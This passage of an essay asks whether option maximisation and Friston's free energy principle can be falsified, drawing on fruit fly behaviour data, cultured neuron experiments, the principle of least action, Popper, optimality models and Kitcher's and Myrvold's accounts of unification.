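where a bout is one uninterrupted stretch of a behaviour. In one of their simulations, a particle in a box either circles, which takes it 9.2 units of time on average to reach a wall, or drifts straight across, which takes 0.65. If it starts both equally often, it spends 9.2/(9.2 + 0.65), or about 93 per cent of its time circling. An observer might conclude that it likes circling. As they put it, such a record "looks optimized, yet nothing has been optimized".

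They then examined 47 recordings of fruit flies, lasting from about one day to nearly eight, with the flies' behaviour sorted into nine types. Sitting idle accounted for a median of 13 per cent of bouts but 49 per cent of the time. In 46 of the 47 flies, the behaviour that started most often was not the one that took up the most time. Individual flies were also consistent in how long they sat still. Between the two halves of a fly's recording, the average length of its idle bouts correlated strongly (0.85), while the share of its bouts that were idle correlated only weakly (0.24).

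These figures are a reason for caution in inferring what an animal values from how it spends its time. But the formula for the share of time is true of any finished recording by arithmetic, so it would hold equally well for flies that were maximising something. Idle bouts made up 13 per cent of bouts and 49 per cent of the time, which means they lasted nearly four times as long as the average bout, but this doesn't explain why.

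The model makes a riskier prediction about how much the idle share varies between stretches of a recording. In its simplest form, stretches four times as long should have a quarter of the variance. In the flies, the variance fell only to between half and nine tenths. Takahashi and El Hady attribute this to a few extremely long idle bouts. They support the explanation with separate measurements of bout length, so it isn't ad hoc, but the simplest version of the null model is wrong about these flies.

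The null model also implies a form of the matching law, in which animals divide their time among options in proportion to how long a visit to each one lasts. Herrnstein's pigeons divided their pecks in proportion to the food they received from each key. The null model can explain that result only if more food at a key makes each visit longer, and nothing in the model implies that it would.

Takahashi and El Hady aim their argument at theories of reinforcement and choice and don't discuss option maximisation, but their flies pose a problem for it. Suppose a fly can perform nine behaviours, all equally safe and equally good for its future. With β at 0, a maximum occupancy agent would pick each with a probability of one in nine at every step, so it would change its behaviour at eight steps out of nine on average. Real flies sit still for long periods. A defender could say that sitting still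 saves energy and so keeps the fly alive to do other things later. If so, flies with plenty of food should sit still less than hungry ones, as the simulated agent wandered more when it had energy to spare.

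## Is a unifying principle worth keeping if no observation could refute it?

After having to explain away the flies, the smokers and the students with their early deadlines, a defender of option maximisation might decide to claim less. They could treat "agents keep their options open" as a framework for building theories about particular animals, and we should then judge it by how good those theories are. Supporters of the free energy principle already defend it this way, and the debate over their defence is the best guide to what option theorists would gain and lose by doing the same.

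### Snowflakes with wings

Friston starts from the fact that a living thing stays within a small part of the states it could be in. A fish is nearly always in water, and a person's temperature is nearly always close to 37 °C. Colombo and Wright (2018), in *First principles in the life sciences*, retell an illustration that Friston published with Klaas Stephan. An ordinary snowflake melts as it falls into warmer air, but a snowflake with wings could fly back up whenever it got too warm, and so remain a snowflake.

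The theory measures how unusual a sensation is for a creature by its surprise, −ln p, where p is the probability of that sensation for a creature of its kind. If a fish senses water 999 times in a thousand, sensing water has a surprise of 0.001 and sensing air has a surprise of 6.9. Living things usually can't calculate surprise, because they would have to consider every possible cause of what they sense. According to Friston, they reduce a quantity that is easier to work out:

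free energy = surprise + mismatch

The mismatch measures how far the creature's beliefs about the causes of its sensations are from the best beliefs it could hold. It can't be negative, so free energy is never less than surprise.

Suppose an animal hears a rustle. Cats are nearby 10 per cent of the time, and the animal hears a rustle with probability 0.8 if there is a cat and 0.2 if there isn't. The probability of a rustle is 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.26, so the surprise is 1.35. If the animal keeps its estimate of the chance of a cat at 10 per cent, the mismatch is 0.12 and the free energy, which is the sum of the two, is 1.47. If it raises its estimate to the correct value of 31 per cent, the mismatch disappears. To reduce free energy further, the animal has to act, perhaps by moving somewhere quieter. Perception and action therefore both reduce the same quantity, which is why supporters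 regard the principle as a unified theory.

### Why Friston thinks nobody can refute it

Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2022), in *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple*, ask what things must do if they exist, rather than what they must do in order to exist, as biologists often ask. They assume that a thing is subject to random disturbances, has a boundary through which its inside and outside affect each other, and keeps returning to certain characteristic states. It follows mathematically that the thing tends, on average, to move towards its more probable states.

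A marble in a constantly shaken bowl of syrup is a simple case. Its velocity is −kx plus noise, where x is its position relative to the lowest point, k depends on the steepness of the bowl, and Γ is the strength of the noise. Over a long time, its positions form a bell curve around the lowest point with a variance of Γ/k, so the surprise of finding it at x is kx²/2Γ plus a constant. Multiplying the slope of this function by −Γ gives −kx, the marble's average velocity at x, so the marble moves on average in the direction that reduces its surprise. But we worked out the surprise from where the marble spends its time, so if the lowest point had been further to the left, the marble would have reduced its surprise by going there. Shah's function similarly gave the highest score to whatever the agent did.

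Friston and colleagues accept that the principle is "not a falsifiable theory about the way 'things' behave". The philosopher Jakob Hohwy agrees. He regards the principle as an analysis of what it means for a self-organising system to exist, together with some mathematics, and thinks it should guide scientists in building theories that experiments can test. One of these is predictive coding, the theory that the brain predicts its input and passes on only the errors. Deriving predictive coding from the principle requires further assumptions, such as that the brain represents its uncertainty as a bell curve. If an experiment showed that some brain doesn't work by predictive coding, Hohwy would give up the theory for that brain and keep the principle.

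Colombo and Wright find the principle's status unclear. They reconstruct the reasoning behind it in seven steps, ending with the claim that any system that minimises free energy will keep itself intact. But in 2013 Friston had made a different claim, that systems that don't minimise free energy can't exist. The first claim could be true without the second, just as some people may stay fit without jogging even if everyone who jogs daily stays fit. A theory of all living things needs Friston's version. A defender can make it true by defining surprise from a thing's usual states, as we did for the marble, but the claim then implies nothing about which states those will be.

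Colombo and Wright also point out that the principle fits badly with two common approaches in biology. Some biologists doubt that mathematics borrowed from physics suits whole organisms, and others think that explaining something in biology means describing its parts and what they do. Colombo and Wright recommend pursuing the principle alongside these approaches rather than abandoning it.

### Equations that are not about anything

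In *The math is not the territory*, Andrews (2021) defends the principle by conceding that it has no empirical content. In 1910 Alfred Lotka wrote down equations for the concentrations of chemicals in a reaction. In 1926 Vito Volterra used equivalent equations for fish in the Adriatic, where predators had multiplied when the First World War stopped most fishing. The equations describe chemicals or fish only once somebody states what the letters stand for, so a count of fish could refute Volterra's claim about the Adriatic but not the equations themselves.

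Andrews thinks the free energy principle is a set of equations of this kind, and that demanding it be falsifiable is a category mistake. Supporters make a similar mistake if they treat its theorems as discoveries about living things. Andrews criticises Colombo and Wright for assuming, without enough justification, that the probabilities in the principle are real features of organisms. Their assumption is partly excusable because, as Andrews admits, Friston tends to describe the mathematics too literally.

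This defence works, but if the principle is an uninterpreted piece of mathematics, it no longer implies that all living things minimise a quantity, so a supporter can't cite it as a reason to believe that they do.

Friston and his colleagues want to keep more of the principle than Andrews allows. In *On the map-territory fallacy fallacy* (2022, revised 2025), Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and Friston deny that they confuse a mathematical map with the territory, replying that the principle is a way of modelling things that can themselves be modelled as making inferences. In 2025 the philosopher Michael Kirchhoff argued in *The Idealized Mind* that brains perform such inferences only in an idealised description. Friston, in *The Physics of ‘As If’*, answers that the description can be exact at a suitable scale, just as an astronomer can treat the moon as a sphere when calculating its path. But the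 astronomer's calculation can turn out wrong at the next eclipse, and a neuroscientist runs a similar risk only by specifying the brain's model of the world before looking at the activity it is supposed to explain.

The principle also has competitors that are just as general. *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (2025) derives the same balance of forces from a formula biologists use to describe how a trait's average changes, and recommends this derivation as more transparent. If both formalisms can describe any case of learning, a successful description can't help us choose between them.

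Steven Byrnes, an AI researcher, calls the free energy principle an unfalsifiable tautology in *Why I’m not into the Free Energy Principle*, but notes that the same is true of any mathematical theorem. He objects to using it as a theory of the whole brain, including the circuit that regulates the heart rate. *A reply to Byrnes on the Free Energy Principle* compares active inference to Newton's mechanics, which is useful though not the final theory. Newton's mechanics proved useful through centuries of accurate predictions, so the comparison raises the question of what theories based on free energy have predicted.

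### Predicting how neurons will learn

*Information as Maximum-Caliber Deviation* (2026) reports that some researchers think the predictions of active inference differ too little from those of other theories to be falsifiable. But it also reports recent attempts to tell the theories apart, and the simulated agents with two feeders showed that active inference and the occupancy principle can predict different behaviour.

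The most detailed test used living cells. In *Experimental validation of the free-energy principle with in vitro neural networks* (2023), Isomura, Kotani and colleagues acknowledge that the principle can arguably describe any biological data, so describing data in its terms isn't enough to validate it. They therefore tried to predict data they had not yet used.

Researchers grew brain cells from rat embryos on a dish with 64 electrodes. Two hidden sources switched on and off at random, and 32 of the electrodes delivered a mixture of the two as electrical pulses. Half of these electrodes followed source 1 with 75 per cent probability and source 2 with 25 per cent probability, and the other half did the reverse. Separating the sources is like picking out one of two voices at a party. After 100 sessions of 256 seconds, some cells responded mainly to source 1 and others mainly to source 2.

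Isomura and colleagues modelled the cells as a simple network whose activity and learning both reduce a single quantity, and showed that this quantity has the same mathematical form as free energy. They estimated the model's settings from the first ten sessions, then predicted the other 90 without further recordings. The squared errors in the predicted connection strengths stayed below 4 per cent of the squared strengths, so the errors could be up to about a fifth of the size of the strengths. They also report predicting more than 80 per cent of the cells' responses in the last session.

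Drugs provided a further test. In the model, a cell's excitability corresponds to the assumed probability that a source is on. Learning failed in the model when this probability was set to 80 or 20 per cent instead of the correct 50. The cells likewise failed to specialise properly when a drug made them too excitable or not excitable enough.

These predictions could easily have been wrong. If the connections had changed in some other way, Isomura and colleagues would have had to give up their model of the cells, but not the principle. By the same reasoning, the predictions' success supports the model. The researchers could have made the same predictions without mentioning free energy, because the cost function is the same under either name. The principle contributed the idea that one cost function should govern both how cells respond and how their connections change, which let the researchers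 use early responses to predict later connections. *Dissociated neuronal cultures as model systems for self-organized prediction*, a review of such experiments, calls the study the most direct evidence yet for this kind of inference in cultured cells. The study is not evidence about behaviour, because the cells could not affect the pulses they received.

### The comparison with least action

Friston often compares his principle to the principle of least action in physics, and in a StarTalk interview he described both as methods. *On Bayesian Mechanics* (2022) makes the comparison by distinguishing a mechanical theory, which explains how a system behaves, from a principle, which explains why.

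To use the principle of least action, a physicist first writes down a Lagrangian, which for a thrown ball is its energy of motion minus its energy of height:

L = ½mv² − mgh

Here m is the ball's mass, v its speed, h its height and g the strength of gravity. The action of a path is the total of L over the time the path takes, and the ball follows the path with the least action. (In some systems the action is only stationary, meaning that tiny changes to the path leave it almost the same.) Suppose a 1-kilogram ball goes straight up and returns after two seconds, with g taken as 10 metres per second squared and no air resistance. Smooth paths that peak at 4 metres and at 6 metres both have an action of −32 joule-seconds. A path that peaks at 5 metres has an action of −33.3, the lowest possible, so the ball should rise 5 metres.

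If the ball rose 6 metres, we could save the principle by changing g to 12. But that value would give wrong answers for every other ball and for the moon. The moon is about 60 times as far from the centre of the earth as we are, so gravity should be 60² = 3,600 times weaker there. Dividing 9.8, the measured value of g, by 3,600 gives about 0.0027 metres per second squared, the acceleration that keeps the moon in its orbit. The principle of least action is useful because a short list of Lagrangians, with constants that physicists measure once, covers a very wide range of phenomena.

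In theories based on free energy, the counterpart of the Lagrangian is the generative model, an account of how the creature's sensations arise. Friston and colleagues say, correctly, that committing to a particular generative model gives you a falsifiable theory. But researchers have so far written new generative models for new tasks, whereas physicists don't need a new Lagrangian for every ball. The comparison with physics would be more convincing if one generative model, with its parameters fixed, covered many tasks or species.

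Another difference, pointed out in *A Mathematical Walkthrough and Discussion of the Free Energy Principle* (2021), is that some conceivable kinds of motion don't follow from any action principle, so physicists could have discovered that the world doesn't obey one. The paper suggests Noether's theorem as a closer analogy to the free energy principle, and Friston and colleagues concede in a footnote that it may be a better one. The theorem implies, for example, that if the laws governing a system don't change over time, its energy is conserved. No experiment could refute the theorem, but one could show that it doesn't apply to a particular system.

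Similarly, the free energy principle assumes that a system keeps returning to the same states, but a caterpillar that becomes a butterfly doesn't do this, and neither does an animal that ages and dies. The principle's assumptions can hold for them only approximately and for a limited time. Researchers can investigate whether its conclusions still hold approximately, and Friston and colleagues allow that the principle may be falsifiable to the extent that it is about a particular class of real things.

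### How Popper changed his mind about Darwin

In *A preposterous principle*, Hohwy compared the free energy principle to evolution, but he later thought that the two differ because evidence could refute the theory of natural selection. Popper also came to think that natural selection could be tested, but in 1974 he had described Darwinism as a "metaphysical research programme", meaning an untestable framework for testable theories. He worried that "the fittest survive" came close to meaning that the survivors survive. He still considered the theory invaluable because it helped biologists understand, for example, how bacteria adapt to penicillin.

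In a 1977 lecture in Cambridge, Popper took back his earlier view of natural selection. He now thought the theory could be stated in a form that was far from a tautology. The boldest form held that all complex organs and all forms of animal behaviour evolved because they were useful to survival. Popper thought this version could be refuted and had been, since the peacock's tail does not help the bird survive. Darwin had explained the tail by sexual selection, the advantage of attracting mates. This left the more modest theory that natural selection explains a great deal, and the research programme of finding out case by case how much.

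By contrast, Popper kept the assumption that people act appropriately to their situation, which he called the rationality principle, even though he thought it was false. One reason was that a description of a person's situation is more informative and easier to test than the principle, so we learn more by revising the description. If two economists both assume that a shopper acts appropriately but disagree about what the shopper knows, they can test their disagreement although the assumption they share isn't strictly true.

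Option theorists could follow either example. They could state a bold version of their hypothesis, let the exceptions refute it, and then find out how much behaviour a more modest version explains. Or they could keep "agents maximise options" as a convenient assumption and use it to infer what animals know and how far ahead they look. Treating it as an assumption might be fruitful, but the results wouldn't be evidence that agents maximise options, because the theorists would have to attribute every failed prediction to something else.

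### Does nature optimise?

Biologists had a similar argument about optimality models, which predict an animal's behaviour by calculating what would leave it the most offspring. Geoffrey Parker used one to study how long male dung flies mate. A male that stays longer fertilises more of the female's eggs, but each extra minute adds less, and he could spend that time looking for another female. Parker's model predicted that males would stay about 41 minutes, and they stayed about 36.

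John Maynard Smith argued in 1978 that biologists who compare an optimisation model with the facts are testing its specific assumptions, not whether nature optimises. In a model of dung fly mating, these assumptions include how quickly the eggs are fertilised and how long a male takes to find another female. If the prediction fails, he argued, biologists should look for a mistake in the assumptions. This makes sense for a biologist who wants to understand dung flies, but it leaves the general claim untested.

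Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober replied in 1994 that biologists could test the general claim by combining the results for many traits. For each trait, they would build a model in which only natural selection operates and check whether its predictions are accurate. Selection usually produces the best available result if these models succeed for most traits, but not if they fail for most. Orzack and Sober also wanted biologists to examine individuals, not just averages. If half the flies always stayed for 31 minutes and the other half for 51, the average would be exactly the 41 minutes the model predicts, but no fly would stay that long.

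This is a good answer to the Duhem–Quine problem, because a defender can blame the assumptions when a few tests fail, but not when most do. Suppose researchers test option maximisation on 20 unrelated behaviours and, as at the fork, a false assumption has about a one in four chance of spoiling each test. If the hypothesis is true, they should expect about five failures, and the probability of 12 or more is about one in a thousand. They could therefore reject the hypothesis after 12 failures without knowing which assumptions were false.

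The researchers would have to choose the 20 behaviours beforehand and accept each result. In 1996 Robert Brandon and Mark Rausher criticised Orzack and Sober's procedure as biased towards the claim that nature optimises. To avoid a similar bias, researchers should score a rival hypothesis, such as habit, on the same behaviours.

### When many explanations share a pattern

Supporters of free energy and supporters of option maximisation both point out how much their theories unify. The philosopher Philip Kitcher argued in 1981 that this kind of unification is what makes science explanatory. In his account, scientists explain things by reusing a few patterns of argument. A pattern is an argument with blanks and instructions for filling them in. Newton's pattern, for example, has blanks for an object's mass and the forces on it, and the conclusion describes how the object moves.

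Kitcher saw that some patterns unify everything too easily. Consider this one:

God wants it to be the case that P. Whatever God wants to be the case is the case. Therefore P.

We can derive any fact from this pattern by substituting that fact for P. Kitcher called such unification spurious. He required patterns to be stringent, meaning that the instructions for filling the blanks must limit what we can derive.

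The some-quantity claim also has a pattern:

The agent maximises Q. Of the available actions, x produces the most Q. Therefore the agent does x.

If Q can stand for anything, we can derive any action, and the unification is as spurious as in the argument about God. The pattern is stringent if Q has to be empowerment, with a fixed number of steps and a fixed list of what the agent can sense. Kiefer's claim that agents maximise entropy under some constraint falls in between, since its stringency depends on which constraints we allow.

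On Kitcher's account, a theory unifies more when it explains the same phenomena with fewer patterns of argument. Researchers used causal entropic forces to explain the particle that moves to the middle of its box, the occupancy principle to explain the mouse that lures away a cat, and a count of recipes to explain the person who combines items in an alchemy game. All three explanations can be described as "keeping options open", but they are three related patterns rather than one, so the theory unifies less than that phrase suggests.

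### When is unification evidence?

A theory can unify many facts and still be false. The philosopher Wayne Myrvold showed in 2003 that one kind of unification does make a theory more probable. Let the support that a fact gives a theory be the logarithm of the factor by which it raises the theory's probability. Myrvold proved that for two facts

support from both = support from the first + support from the second + U

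where U measures how much more informative the theory makes one fact about the other. If U is positive, the two facts together support the theory more than the separate amounts would suggest.

Suppose that in two versions of the occupancy principle, a rat's discount factor γ is equally likely to be 0.5 or 0.9. The unified version gives the rat the same γ in every task, while the other gives each task its own. In the first of two tests, the rat has energy for ten moves and must choose between the food and the hall. By the earlier calculations, it should usually prefer the food if γ is 0.9 and the hall if γ is 0.5. In the second test, we measure how often a well-fed rat turns right at the original fork, which should be about 78 per cent of the time if γ is 0.9 and 67 per cent if it is 0.5.

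Suppose both tests point clearly to 0.9. Each version gave each result a probability of ½, so either test alone supports both versions equally. But the unified version gave the pair of results a probability of ½, while the other gave it ½ × ½ = ¼. The pair is twice as probable under the unified version, so that version's U is one bit higher. If γ could have had any of ten values, all equally likely and easy to tell apart, the results would have favoured the unified version by ten to one.

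The unified version gained this advantage because it could have been refuted. If one test had pointed to 0.9 and the other to 0.5, it would have failed, while the version with a separate γ for each task would have survived. Newton's theory was exposed to refutation in the same way because it made falling balls informative about the moon, as was Isomura and colleagues' model because it made cells' early responses informative about their later connections. The free energy principle can't gain anything this way if it is a mathematical truth, because anyone who accepts the proof already gives it a probability of 1.

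Marc Lange objected to Myrvold in 2004 that a hypothesis can make facts informative about each other without unifying them. For example, the hypothesis that rats that are patient in one test are patient in the other doesn't involve options, but it also gains support if both tests point to 0.9. To support option maximisation in particular, the tests would have to agree on something that a merely patient rat would not do, such as choosing a dry room with two exits over a slippery hall with four.

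Option maximisation has not yet gained much support of this kind. Brändle and colleagues measured empowerment differently from Lidayan and colleagues, and neither group used a setting estimated in one task to predict what the same people would do in another. Yiu and colleagues' experiment comes closest to such a comparison, and there, fitting the occupancy principle to the children's choices required different values of β for work and for play.
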